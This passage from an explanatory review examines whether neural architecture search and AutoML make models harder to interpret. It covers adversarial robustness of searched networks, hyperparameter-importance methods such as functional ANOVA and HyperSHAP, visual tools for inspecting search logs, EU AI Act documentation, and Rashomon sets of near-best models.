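The same preference for fast learners may make networks less secure. Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, compared networks from ten search methods with seven hand-built ones, including ResNet and DenseNet, all trained with the same settings. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was similar, at 96.7% to 97.2% for the searched networks and 95.1% to 96.8% for the hand-built ones. Pang and colleagues then changed images very slightly to make the networks misclassify them, which worked more often on the searched networks. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against those networks more than 75% of the time, even when the aim was to make the network choose the label it had rated least likely.

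Pang and colleagues trace this vulnerability to the smooth loss surfaces and steady gradients that make such networks quick to train, since an attacker can follow the gradients too. They suggest using deeper cells and fewer connections that only copy data, though these changes somewhat reduce accuracy and lengthen the search.

This is the closest anyone has come to a matched comparison across many search methods, and it makes it more plausible that searched and hand-built networks also differ in how easy they are to inspect. But it does not show which would be easier, since an attacker can fool a small linear model whose weights are all visible, and a network that resists attack may still be impossible to follow. Smooth gradients might even help with saliency maps, many of which use gradients to mark the pixels that most affect a prediction.

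One of the ten methods drew designs at random from the same space, so it was not really a search. Some of the weakness may therefore come from the space, which people defined, rather than from the program that explored it.

### Making the search readable instead

In *Disentangled Neural Architecture Search*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) set out to make the search less opaque. They disentangled the controller, the part of the program that proposes designs. The title can easily be misread as a claim that the resulting networks are readable.

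Zheng and colleagues' controller converts each network design into a short list of numbers. They train it to make each number control one recognisable property, such as the operation in a certain layer. A second component uses the list to predict the design's accuracy and how much computation it needs, and a third turns the list back into a design. When they moved the 24th number from −0.4 to 0.4, only the operation in the third layer changed. The tenth number controlled how many layers the design had.

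The search then samples mostly near the values used in the best designs so far. If the top three have −0.28, −0.16 and −0.19 for some number, it samples mostly within 0.05 of those values. On NASBench-101, a published table of 423,624 designs with their accuracies, the search found a network with 94.21% accuracy using less than a thirteenth of the baselines' computation.

A person can use such a controller to see, for example, that an extra layer tends to help. Other researchers have looked for recurring wiring patterns, or motifs, for the same purpose. But someone still has to train the winning network after the search ends, and describing its layout with a list of numbers doesn't make its millions of weights easier to interpret.

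### One direct comparison, on molecules

Chakraborty and Minary (2025) applied the same inspection test to searched and hand-built networks in *DARTS-GT*. The networks are graph transformers, which work on data such as molecules, where atoms are nodes and bonds are links. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head gives some nodes more weight than others. The search chose one of three hand-designed operations for each layer. The two hand-built networks were a standard graph transformer and a more elaborate design, GPS.

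The test switches off one head at a time and measures how much worse the prediction gets. For head $h$ and molecule $G_i$ with true answer $y_i$, the change is

$$\delta_{h,i} = \text{loss}\left(f^{-h}(G_i), y_i\right) - \text{loss}\left(f(G_i), y_i\right)$$

where $f$ is the full network and $f^{-h}$ the network without that head. Two scores follow from this. Specialization is the standard deviation of $\delta$ across heads, so it is high when a few heads matter much more than the rest. Focus takes the five most important heads, lists the tenth of the nodes that each weights most heavily, and measures how much these lists overlap. Both are medians over all the molecules in a dataset. MolHIV asks whether a molecule inhibits HIV, and Peptides-struct asks about the structure of short protein chains. Attention can be dense, covering all pairs of nodes, or sparse, covering only linked ones.

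| Dataset | Network | Specialization | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolHIV | Standard, sparse | 0.000634 | 0.533 |
| MolHIV | GPS, sparse | 0.000044 | 0.573 |
| MolHIV | GPS, dense | 0.000091 | 0.111 |
| MolHIV | Searched, sparse | 0.00124 | 0.555 |
| Peptides-struct | Standard, dense | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| Peptides-struct | GPS, dense | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Peptides-struct | Searched, dense | 0.044 | 0.129 |

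Chakraborty and Minary conclude in their abstract that the searched designs were "consistently" more interpretable. Their table is more mixed, with the searched network ranking first on one score and second on the other in each dataset. This is still a good result for search and no sign that it makes networks harder to inspect, but it rests on two datasets and on scores they invented. They also did not match the networks for accuracy.

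The comparison also mixes the effect of search with the effect of a change made by hand. Chakraborty and Minary redesigned the attention mechanism before the search began, and the redesign, rather than the search, may have improved the scores. They also trained versions of their network with the same operation in every layer, which would have been a good control, but they reported accuracy and not interpretability scores for those versions.

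On MolHIV, the human designers' choice of attention type affected Focus much more than whether a network was found by search. When GPS used dense instead of sparse attention, its Focus fell from 0.573 to 0.111. The three networks with sparse attention, one searched and two hand-built, all scored between 0.533 and 0.573.

The experiment also showed that a person can easily misread a hand-built network. For one protein chain, the GPS attention head that looked busiest on the plot mattered little to the prediction, while one that looked almost blank mattered most.

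### Parts that people designed

A more general reason to expect only a modest difference is that search programs mostly assemble networks from parts that people invented. Philipp complains that architecture searches end up close to designs that are often decades old. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020) write in *A Survey on Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* that the limits on a search space "represent the human intervention". They say tight limits make it easy to find a good network but rule out really new ones. Most of the operations in Pang and colleagues' search space were convolutions and pooling of various sizes, which any designer of image networks would recognise.

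If a network found by search is made of familiar parts, investigators can inspect those parts with familiar tools. For example, they can find which images most strongly activate a convolutional filter, whether a person or a program put it there. However, the way the parts are connected may be unfamiliar.

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, attribute opacity to superposition, in which a network learns to represent more features than it has units, so each unit helps represent several unrelated features. They regard superposition as an expected result of training densely connected networks, not a quirk of particular designs. If they are right, a network found by search and a hand-built one of similar size will be hard to inspect for the same reason, and choosing one over the other will not help much.

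They do think some design constraints can help. They cite an experiment in which penalizing connections between distant units made networks more modular and easier to interpret, with a slight loss of performance on small tasks. A search could apply such a penalty as easily as a person could. Liu and colleagues also describe searches that used genetic programming, which evolves small programs, and produced readable networks, though only shallow ones.

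### Networks designed by language models

The argument from familiar parts is weaker for coding agents, which several systems now use to design networks, because they have no fixed list of operations. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, a version of the attention mechanism in most language models that needs less computation, and produced 105 designs that beat earlier ones. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) reports 1,162 new designs for language models with 14 to 350 million parameters. The best outperformed well-known designs such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine benchmarks.

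An agent can write any layer it can express in code, but its designs may stay close to what it has read. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) instructs its agent to propose both careful refinements and exploratory ideas that involve significant changes. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), which tests agents on computer hardware design, found that most of the agents' improvements came from combining and tuning existing human designs. The only design judged novel, a rule for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, did worse than the standard rule. Agents that design neural networks may behave differently, but if they do not, their networks will contain few parts that a specialist has never seen.

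Agents can also write down why they made a change, which an evolutionary search cannot. The system in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) keeps a list of hypotheses about what makes a vision network work, with the evidence and a confidence value for each. It treats a hypothesis as confirmed when confidence is above 0.75 and refuted when it is below 0.25, and gives the list to the agent before it designs the next network. Few human designers keep such careful notes. But the notes are about which designs score well, and confirming that a layer is useful does not explain what it has learned.

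No published study appears to inspect agent-designed networks alongside hand-built ones of equal size and accuracy. Designs such as those of Cheng and colleagues would suit such a study, because they are small enough to retrain and standard language models of the same size exist.

### A comparison that would settle the matter

Tests of how easily a network can be inspected already exist, at least for images. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) introduced a way to match individual units with visual concepts and used it to compare architectures and training methods. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected more than 130,000 human responses about what 767 units in nine models respond to, and found that larger models and datasets did not make the units easier to understand. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability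 at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) developed an automatic score that correlates well with such human judgements, so researchers could now test whole networks.

A fair experiment would need four groups of networks:

- designs by people with no restrictions;
- designs by people who may use only the operations in the search space;
- designs found by search in that space;
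- designs drawn from the space at random.

The restricted human designs and the random designs are meant to separate the effect of the search from the effect of the components it uses. If random designs were as hard to inspect as searched ones, and both were harder than the restricted human designs, the likely cause would be the lack of a human designer rather than the search's optimization for accuracy. If only the searched designs were harder to inspect, the cause might be the search's objective or its tendency to favor networks that learn quickly.

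All the networks would need the same training data and settings, about the same number of parameters, and the same accuracy. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found large differences in interpretability among common vision models, with smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually less interpretable. Without matching, networks found by search might seem easier to inspect only because they happened to be more accurate. Matching would be hardest for the random designs, many of which would be too inaccurate to include.

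The number of designs would matter more than the number of units tested in each. Suppose the interpretability score varies between designs of the same kind with a standard deviation of 0.05. With ten designs in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

$$0.05 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{10}} \approx 0.022$$

so a true gap of less than about 0.045 could easily be missed. Forty designs per group would halve that. Chakraborty and Minary had one searched design method and two rivals, far too few to say anything about search in general.

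For language models, researchers would probably use sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activity into a larger set of features that each have one meaning. Differences in how the features are measured could easily hide differences between the networks. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that differences in design and experimental settings make it hard to draw conclusions about how well the technique works. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in automatic interpretability scores. Researchers would therefore have to fix the whole procedure in advance and use it on every network.

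The last test should involve people. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a simple measure of whether an explanation helps someone predict what a model will do:

$$\text{Utility} = P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

Suppose participants correctly guess a hand-built network's answers to new images 60% of the time without help and 72% of the time after studying its units, so the utility is 0.12. If studying a searched network in the same way raises their accuracy only from 60% to 64%, its utility is 0.04, and it is harder to inspect in a way that matters to its users. Researchers could also test repair instead of prediction. They could plant a fault in every network, for example by adding a watermark to all the training photographs of dogs, and count how many participants find and remove the fault.

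Such an experiment might well show that designs vary far more within each group than between the groups. Knowing that a network came from a search would then help little in predicting how hard it is to inspect, and anyone who needed an inspectable network would have to test the one they had.

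## Whether a search can explain the choices it made

The lender cannot tell from inspecting its finished model why the search chose it over the other candidates. If the risk department asks why the boosted trees have a depth of six, the evidence is in the log of 5,000 trials. Several methods use such a log to explain the search's choices. Most adapt techniques for explaining predictions, replacing income and missed payments with hyperparameters, and the predicted risk with the validation score.

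### How much each hyperparameter matters

Changing only the depth and comparing the scores shows the effect of depth for just one choice of the other settings, as Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014) point out in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since ten hyperparameters with ten values each allow ten billion configurations. Hutter and colleagues instead fit a random forest to the logged trials. The forest predicts a score for any configuration, and they use those predictions for the rest of the analysis.

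A forest makes the necessary averages quick to compute. Each of its trees cuts the search space into boxes and predicts one score for each. To find the average score at depth six, the software takes every box that contains depth six and weights its score by how much of the other settings' combined range the box covers.

Functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, then divides the variation in the predicted score among the hyperparameters:

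$$\hat f_U(\theta_U)=\hat a_U(\theta_U)-\sum_{W\subsetneq U}\hat f_W(\theta_W),\qquad F_U=\frac{V_U}{V}$$

Here $U$ is a group of one or more hyperparameters, and $\hat a_U(\theta_U)$ is the average predicted score when they have the values $\theta_U$. Subtracting the overall mean and the effects of all smaller groups $W$ within $U$ leaves the effect specific to $U$. $V_U$ is the variance of that effect, $V$ is the variance of the predicted score over the whole search space, and $F_U$ is the group's share of $V$.

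Suppose the lender's search could choose only between two learning rates and two depths, the software's defaults and one alternative to each, with these validation scores:

| | Default depth | Alternative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Default learning rate | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Alternative learning rate | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The mean is 0.845. The two learning rates average 0.81 and 0.88, each 0.035 away from the mean, so the variance due to the learning rate is $0.035^2$, or 0.001225. The two depths average 0.83 and 0.86, which gives $0.015^2$, or 0.000225. The interaction shifts each cell by 0.005, which gives $0.005^2$, or 0.000025. The learning rate therefore accounts for 83% of the variance, depth for 15% and their interaction for 2%.

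Hutter and colleagues found that a few hyperparameters cause most of the variation in performance in real search spaces, even when there are very many hyperparameters. van Rijn and Hutter (2018) applied the method to support vector machines, random forests and AdaBoost on 100 datasets and found that the trends carried over to new datasets. A risk department can therefore ask for reasons for only the two or three settings that matter.

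### Which values do well, and where the curve misleads

The 83% does not show which learning rates are better, but a plot of the average $\hat a_U$ for a single hyperparameter against its values can. This plot is a partial dependence curve for the search. Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) warn in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots* that the curve can mislead because the search was efficient.

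Bayesian optimisation runs most of its trials in regions that look promising, so its surrogate model has little data about the others. A partial dependence curve computed from the surrogate still gives all regions equal weight. Suppose the learning rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the search soon concentrates on values below 0.1. Nine tenths of the average in the curve for depth then comes from learning rates that the search hardly tried. A random search would waste more trials on bad configurations, but its log would be better evidence about them.

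Moosbauer and colleagues first add a confidence band to the curve, using the surrogate's own uncertainty:

$$v(a)\approx\frac{\sigma^2(a,b_1)+\sigma^2(a,b_2)+\dots+\sigma^2(a,b_n)}{n}$$

$v(a)$ is the variance that sets the band's width where the plotted hyperparameter equals $a$. Each $b_i$ is a random draw of all the other hyperparameters, and $\sigma^2(a,b_i)$ is the surrogate's variance for that configuration. The exact variance of the average also depends on the covariances between configurations. Leaving them out can make the band too wide but never too narrow, provided the surrogate's variances are right.

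A small decision tree then divides the search space by splitting on the other hyperparameters, for example at a learning rate of 0.1, so that configurations within each part have similar patterns of uncertainty. The user reads the curve for the part that contains the best configuration.

To test this, Moosbauer and colleagues tuned seven hyperparameters of a neural network on 35 classification tasks, with 200 trials per search. After six splits, the bands around the relevant curves were on average 30% to 52% narrower, depending on the hyperparameter. In one search, the curve for the whole space suggested that raising the maximum number of units would increase the network's error, but raising it actually reduced the error. The curve for the smaller region was much closer to the truth.

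However, the "truth" in this test was itself a random forest, trained on 2,000 configurations per task, because retraining the network each time would have taken too much computation. On a synthetic function, where the true curve is known, splitting usually helped, but in two of nine settings it produced narrower bands around less accurate estimates. Moosbauer and colleagues leave open how to check that a surrogate is good enough to interpret.

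With a reliable curve, the lender could tell its risk department that, at low learning rates, depths of five to seven do about equally well and a depth of two does clearly worse. That would justify choosing six over two and show that there is no good reason to choose six over five.

### Dividing the gain among hyperparameters

Functional ANOVA explains variation, but the risk department may care more about improvement. A setting can account for most of the variance simply because some of its values ruin the model. Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSHAP*, divide up the performance itself, using Shapley values from cooperative game theory. The players in the game are hyperparameters, and a function $\nu$ gives a value to every group of them, from the empty group to the full set $N$. The formulas for the shares are

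$$m(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,\nu(L),\qquad \phi(i)=\sum_{S\subseteq N:\,i\in S}\frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

$m(S)$ is the effect that appears only when all the hyperparameters in group $S$ act together. The Shapley value $\phi(i)$ is the sum of hyperparameter $i$'s equal shares of these effects, over every group that includes $i$.

In the lender's example, $\nu$ is 0.80 with both defaults, 0.86 after tuning the learning rate alone, 0.82 after tuning depth alone, and 0.90 after tuning both. The separate effects are 0.06 for the learning rate and 0.02 for depth. The interaction is $0.90-0.86-0.82+0.80=0.02$, which is split equally between the two hyperparameters. The learning rate's share is then 0.07 and depth's is 0.03, which add up to the total gain of 0.10.

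Averaging over all the possible orders of the changes gives the same shares. Changing the learning rate first adds 0.06, and changing it second adds 0.08. An older kind of ablation study switches one setting at a time in a single order, so the learning rate's share would be 0.06 or 0.08 depending on whether it was changed first or second.

The meaning of the shares depends on how one defines $\nu$. Wever and colleagues define five games. In all of them, $\lambda\oplus_S\lambda^0$ is a configuration that takes the settings in $S$ from $\lambda$ and the rest from a baseline $\lambda^0$, usually the defaults.

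| Game | Built from | Value of group $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $(\lambda^0,\lambda^*,D,u)$ | $\mathrm{VAL}_u(\lambda^*\oplus_S\lambda^0,D)$ |
| Sensitivity | $(\lambda^0,\Lambda,p^*,D,u)$ | $\mathbb{V}_{\lambda\sim p^*(\lambda)}\left[\mathrm{VAL}_u(\lambda\oplus_S\lambda^0,D)\right]$ |
| Tunability | $(\lambda^0,\Lambda,D,u)$ | $\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\mathrm{VAL}_u(\lambda\oplus_S\lambda^0,D)$ |
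| Optimizer bias | $(\Lambda,\lambda^0,\mathcal{O},D,u)$ | $\mathrm{VAL}_u\left(\mathcal{O}(D,\Lambda^S),D\right)-\nu_{G_T}(S)$ |
| Multi-dataset | Datasets $D_1,\dots,D_M$ and any game above | $\bigoplus_{i=1}^{M}\nu_G^{D_i}(S)$ |

$\mathrm{VAL}_u$ is the validation score on dataset $D$ under the performance measure $u$, and $\lambda^*$ is the configuration to explain. $\Lambda$ is the search space, $p^*$ is a probability distribution over $\Lambda$, and $\Lambda^S$ is the part of $\Lambda$ where only the settings in $S$ differ from the baseline. $\mathcal{O}$ is the search program, $\nu_{G_T}$ is the value from the tunability game, and the large $\bigoplus$ is an aggregate such as the mean.

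The ablation game is the most direct answer to the risk department's question, because it starts from the defaults and attributes the gain to the settings the search changed. Tunability measures how much the lender could gain by tuning each group of settings as well as possible. Optimizer bias compares the search program's result with the best known one to show which settings the program tuned badly.

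Functional ANOVA is based on the sensitivity game, which Wever and colleagues contrast with tunability in a small example. Two hyperparameters each add 1 to the score when set to their best value. The first has two possible values and the second has $m+1$. Tunability gives each a share of 1, while sensitivity gives the first 1/4 and the second $m/(m+1)^2$, which is 0.09 if it has ten values. Adding useless values to a search space can therefore make a hyperparameter look less important without changing what it contributes to the best model.

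Comparing two games can show that a choice was partly arbitrary. For one language model, most of the improvement in the ablation game was attributed to the initial learning rate. But in the tunability game, the learning rate and the optimizer's momentum were equally important and had a negative interaction, so tuning one left less to gain from tuning the other. The search had tuned the learning rate, but tuning momentum could have produced a similar gain. An analyst who had tuned only the learning rate by hand might never have discovered this.

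Wever and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect known faults. They built one search program that tuned every hyperparameter separately and another that could not change the most important one, weight decay. They were able to detect both faults with the optimizer-bias game. In another test, on two datasets, they used each of several importance measures to pick two hyperparameters, then tuned only that pair. Tuning the pair picked using tunability gave better results than tuning the pairs picked using functional ANOVA or sensitivity.

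The tunability game requires a search for each group of hyperparameters, and the number of groups doubles with each additional hyperparameter. With ten hyperparameters there are 1,024 groups, and one analysis took up to 8.5 hours. Wever and colleagues therefore usually replace real training with a surrogate. If its predictions are off by at most $\epsilon$, each Shapley value is off by at most $2\epsilon$. With an error of up to 0.01, depth's share in the lender's example could be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.05. For the ablation game, the lender could often avoid this error by training every configuration, since there are only 32 if the winner differs from the defaults in five settings.

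### Helpful and harmful patterns in network designs

A neural architecture search chooses a network's wiring as well as its numerical settings, and one cannot plot accuracy against wiring as one can against a number. In *Interpretable Neural Architecture Search via Bayesian Optimisation with Weisfeiler-Lehman Kernels*, Ru, Wan and colleagues (2020) look for motifs, small patterns of connected operations that tend to raise or lower accuracy.

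Their method treats each network as a graph whose nodes are operations, such as convolutions, and whose links show how data flows between them. It first counts the operations of each type. It then relabels every node with its own type and those of its neighbours, counts the new labels, and repeats this to capture larger patterns. Suppose the input in one network feeds two convolutions side by side, and in another it feeds one convolution, which feeds a second. The first count is the same for both networks. After one round of relabelling, the first network has two convolutions next to the input and the second has only one, so the counts differ.

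The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel measures the similarity of two networks $G$ and $G'$ by comparing their counts $\phi_h$ at every level $h$:

$$k(G,G')=\sum_{h=0}^{H}k_{\text{base}}\left(\phi_h(G),\phi_h(G')\right)$$

where $k_{\text{base}}$ can be a simple dot product. A Gaussian process, the surrogate in this search, uses these similarities to predict the accuracy of untried networks. Since the prediction depends on the counts, one can calculate how it would change if a motif occurred slightly more often. Ru and colleagues average this gradient over the networks that contain the motif and divide by its standard deviation. A motif with an average effect of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 4, but one with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.8 scores only 0.5, because its effect varies so much between networks.

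The surrogate was trained on 300 designs from NAS-Bench-201, a published collection of networks with known accuracies. Almost every helpful motif contained a 3-by-3 convolution. Several had parallel connections from the input to more than one convolution, and most of the important motifs involved the input. On 1,000 designs outside the training set, the presence of a helpful or harmful motif predicted accuracy. Motifs learned from one image collection also worked on two others.

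This is better evidence than a designer's account of one successful network, because it tests the pattern on designs that weren't used to find it. Ru and colleagues tested less strictly on the much larger DARTS search space, where they reused the training designs. During that search they also compared small, briefly trained networks, which they admit made the rankings less reliable. Shu and colleagues found that such shortcuts favour networks that learn quickly. A motif could therefore look helpful in this space because it speeds up early training, even if it doesn't make the finished network more accurate.

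### Tools for looking through a search

Visual tools let people explore the log themselves. PipelineProfiler, which Ono, Castelo and colleagues (2020) describe in *PipelineProfiler*, shows a table with one row per pipeline and one column per processing step, with dots marking which pipelines use which steps. Above each column, a bar shows how strongly using that step correlates with the score:

$$\frac{\bar m_1-\bar m_0}{s}\sqrt{\frac{n_1n_0}{n^2}}$$

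Here, $\bar m_1$ and $\bar m_0$ are the average scores of the $n_1$ pipelines with the step and the $n_0$ without it, and $s$ is the standard deviation of all $n$ scores. Suppose 40 of the lender's 100 pipelines select features and average 0.84, and the other 60 average 0.80. If the standard deviation is 0.04, the correlation is 0.49. But the search did not assign feature selection at random. If most of those 40 pipelines also used boosted trees, the trees may explain the higher average. The tool can look for groups of steps that correlate with the score more strongly together than apart. This helps identify interactions, but it does not separate the effect of feature selection from that of the trees.

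A developer of AlphaD3M, an AutoML system, used the tool to find out why the system had classified hand movements poorly. Its best pipeline had an accuracy of 0.79 and ranked 18th among the pipelines from all the competing systems. The table showed that the best pipelines selected features. It also showed that AlphaD3M had wasted time on one-hot encoding, which converts categories into numbers, although every column was already numerical. Pipelines with this step took about ten seconds each, while the others took less than one. After the developer changed how the system handled both steps and gave priority to a promising combination of steps, accuracy rose to 0.88, the highest of any system. The developer made these changes together, so the result does not show how much each contributed, but it does show that a person could learn something useful from the log.

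XAutoML, a tool by Zöller and colleagues, merges all the pipelines from a search into one diagram that grows as the user replays the search. It also plots the values tried for each hyperparameter over time and uses functional ANOVA to rank the hyperparameters by importance. Users can select any pipeline to see post-hoc explanations of it.

Thirty-six people tested XAutoML: 16 data scientists, 11 experts in other fields and 9 AutoML researchers. They first saw a programming notebook with the usual output of an AutoML system, namely a text description of the best pipeline, its test loss and a plot of the loss during the search. They then completed at least 16 tasks in XAutoML with the same data. They rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) before and after these tasks.

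| Statement | After the notebook | After XAutoML |
|---|---|---|
| I understand how good the model is | 3.23 | 4.49 |
| I understand what the model does | 3.03 | 4.34 |
| I have enough information to decide whether to use it | 2.43 | 4.26 |
| I have an idea what happened during the search | 2.74 | 3.71 |
| I would trust a model constructed by AutoML | 2.77 | 4.00 |

Understanding of the search rose less than understanding of the model, and mostly among people who already knew machine learning. Data scientists' ratings of their understanding of the search rose from 2.88 to 4.19, while ratings by experts in other fields rose only from 2.84 to 3.37. Some of these experts lacked the background to follow the search, and others were not interested in it.

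The comparison favoured XAutoML. Everyone used the notebook first, so some of the gain may have come from spending longer with the same models. Zöller and colleagues also acknowledge that simpler charts might have done as well, because the baseline had so few. Self-ratings are also a doubtful measure of understanding. Before using the tool, people with less knowledge of machine learning tended to rate their understanding of the model higher, apparently because they mistook knowing its purpose for knowing how it worked.

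The participants' actions are more convincing. They solved 96% of the tasks, and most of the subject-matter experts rejected AutoML's recommended model after looking at its metrics and a surrogate tree. One AutoML researcher replayed a search that should have built longer and longer pipelines, and noticed that it suddenly switched to very short ones. A bug in the code had caused the switch. The evidence was already in the log, but XAutoML made the fault visible in under two minutes.

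Zöller and colleagues write that users can only make an "educated guess" about how the optimiser chose which models to try, because AutoML systems export those models but not the calculations behind each choice. A system that also saved its surrogate model's predictions and each candidate's acquisition score would remove much of the guesswork.

### What an explanation of the score leaves out

All these methods explain a score, so any flaw in the score also affects the explanation. If the lender forgot to delete the debt-collector column, an analysis of the log might correctly show which settings made the best use of that column, but it would not reveal that the resulting model was useless for new applicants.

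The log also can't show how an option outside the search space would have performed. A lender that left additive models out of its search may be able to explain very well why boosted trees beat logistic regression, but still not know whether an additive model would have matched the boosted trees. The learning rate's share of 0.07 doesn't help the refused applicant, who wants to know what produced the 21%.

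The methods also fit some searches better than others. Hutter and colleagues designed their calculation for spaces as large as Auto-WEKA's, which has 768 dimensions and includes the choice of algorithm. Wever and colleagues leave whole pipelines to future work. The methods are harder to apply to a coding agent, because two of its scripts may have no common list of settings to compare. PipelineProfiler records which steps each pipeline contains, which would be easier to adapt to an agent, though someone would first have to decide what counts as a step.

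### A test: documenting design choices under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation to give the rationale for key design choices. This is a useful test because the documentation must give reasons as well as describe the finished system. A lender that has to meet this requirement could get some of the material from the search.

| Design choice | What the search's records can supply | What a person has to add |
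|---|---|---|
| Deleting the debt-collector column | Nothing, if it happened before the search | Staff fill in the column only after a borrower stops paying |
| The metric | Its name, and often each candidate's score on other metrics | Why this kind of error matters most to the lender |
| The search space | The permitted algorithms and ranges | Why it excludes additive models |
| Boosted trees over logistic regression | The best score of each and the number of trials it had | Whether the gain justifies a model that is harder to read |
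| A depth of six | Depth's share of the gain, and a curve with a confidence band | Whether the advantage should last when interest rates change |
| Averaging nine models | The scores of the average and of its members | Whether the average is worth the extra difficulty of explaining refusals |

Importance analysis could also help decide which choices matter most. A pipeline may have hundreds of settings, and documenting them all would make the important ones hard to find. If depth and the learning rate account for nearly all the gain, the lender can concentrate on those. But the lender should not rely on this ranking alone, because it omits the metric and the deleted column, which may matter more than any hyperparameter.

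It is less clear whether a score counts as a rationale. "Depth six had the lowest validation error" accurately explains why the search chose that depth. A reviewer might accept that explanation for tree depth but still want a different kind of reason for the metric, which the search did not choose. The lender can supply that reason most easily by recording it beside the metric setting when it sets up the search.

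## Whether an explanation of the chosen model holds for others that score as well

A lender that has documented every choice made in its search can still explain only the model it chose. Several hundred of the 5,000 pipelines in its log might score almost as well. If those pipelines rely on different columns, the lender's explanation describes its own model accurately but is a poor guide to why borrowers default. If some of them would have approved the refused applicant, the lender also has to explain why it used this model instead of one of those.

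### Near-best models and how they disagree

The Rashomon set of near-best models takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, define it as

$$R_\epsilon(h_0, M) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : M(h) \ge M(h_0) - \epsilon\}$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of candidate models, $M(h)$ is the score of model $h$, $h_0$ is the best model and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Somebody has to choose the tolerance, and studies express it in different ways. If the lender's best model misclassifies 12% of borrowers, a tolerance of 5% of that error admits models that misclassify up to 12.6%. A tolerance of five percentage points admits models that misclassify 17%.

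For most kinds of model, nobody can list the whole set. Researchers use whichever near-best models their own training runs produced, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the empirical Rashomon set. The same paper separates the number of near-best models from how much their predictions differ and how much they differ in the features they rely on. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. Three of its near-best models might treat the applicant like this:

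| Model | AUC | Applicant's risk | Decision | Three most important features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine (the winner) | 0.800 | 21% | Refuse | Missed payments, loan amount, income |
| Boosted trees | 0.798 | 22% | Refuse | First credit account, term, time in job |
| Random forest | 0.797 | 17% | Approve | Missed payments, loan amount, income |

The boosted trees lead to the same decision as the winner but rely mostly on other columns. The random forest relies on the same columns as the winner but leads to the opposite decision.

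Two common measures of conflicting predictions compare the chosen model with the near-best models. Ambiguity is the share of applicants who would get a different decision from at least one near-best model. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the lender switched to any single near-best model. If there are two near-best models, and each disagrees with the chosen model on a separate 4% of applicants, ambiguity is 8% and discrepancy is 4%.

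An explanation can be faithful to the chosen model even if it doesn't hold for others that score as well. An applicant who asks why the chosen model led to a refusal needs to know only about that model. But a risk manager who asks whether income drives default is asking about borrowers, and should be less confident of the answer if another model predicts default equally well while barely using income.

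### Importance scores from different kinds of model

Most earlier work on Rashomon sets stayed within one kind of model, such as decision trees. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the CASH problem that AutoML solves, in which the search also chooses the algorithm. It uses nine datasets and several kinds of model, including boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, and admits to the set any model whose error is within 5% of the lowest.

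For the COMPAS data on rearrests, the near-best models included 178 sets of boosted trees, 66 neural networks and 33 ordinary decision trees, and every other kind of model appeared at least once. Ewald and colleagues calculated permutation importance for each model and rescaled it so that each model's top feature scored 1. One yes-or-no feature about prior offences scored between 0.25 and 0.6 in most of these models. In a comparison set of only sparse decision trees, it scored near 0 or near 1 in most models. A small tree that has already split on one measure of prior offences probably gains little from splitting on another, while boosted trees can use both.

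Someone who studied only the sparse trees would therefore think the feature is either crucial or irrelevant, even though most other good models give it moderate weight. The lender could make a similar mistake by explaining only its boosted trees.

Readable models have the same problem. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) trained additive models to predict demand for rental bicycles. They varied which features the model could leave out, how many interactions it had, how finely each curve could bend, and which curves had to only rise or only fall. This gave 92 configurations with comparable accuracy but visibly different plots. A manager who saw the plots from only one model could not tell which bends in its curves would be missing from another good model.

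### Averaging the curves of near-best models

One response is to plot what the near-best models have in common. Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, did this for 35 regression datasets. For each one, the AutoML tool H2O trained up to 20 models in at most six minutes. Cavus and colleagues kept the models whose error was within 5% of the lowest and averaged their partial dependence curves:

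$$\bar f_j(x) = \frac{1}{|R_\epsilon|}\sum_{h \in R_\epsilon} \hat f_j^{(h)}(x)$$

Here $\hat f_j^{(h)}(x)$ is model $h$'s average prediction when feature $j$ has the value $x$. They put a band around the averaged curve by repeatedly drawing models from the set at random, with replacement, and averaging their curves each time. They measured coverage, the share of points at which the best model's curve lies inside the band.

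Cavus and colleagues report that coverage was below 70% in most cases, though this was a narrow majority of 15 out of 29 datasets. Coverage across the 29 ranged from 14% to 100%. Another six datasets had only one near-best model and so no coverage figure.

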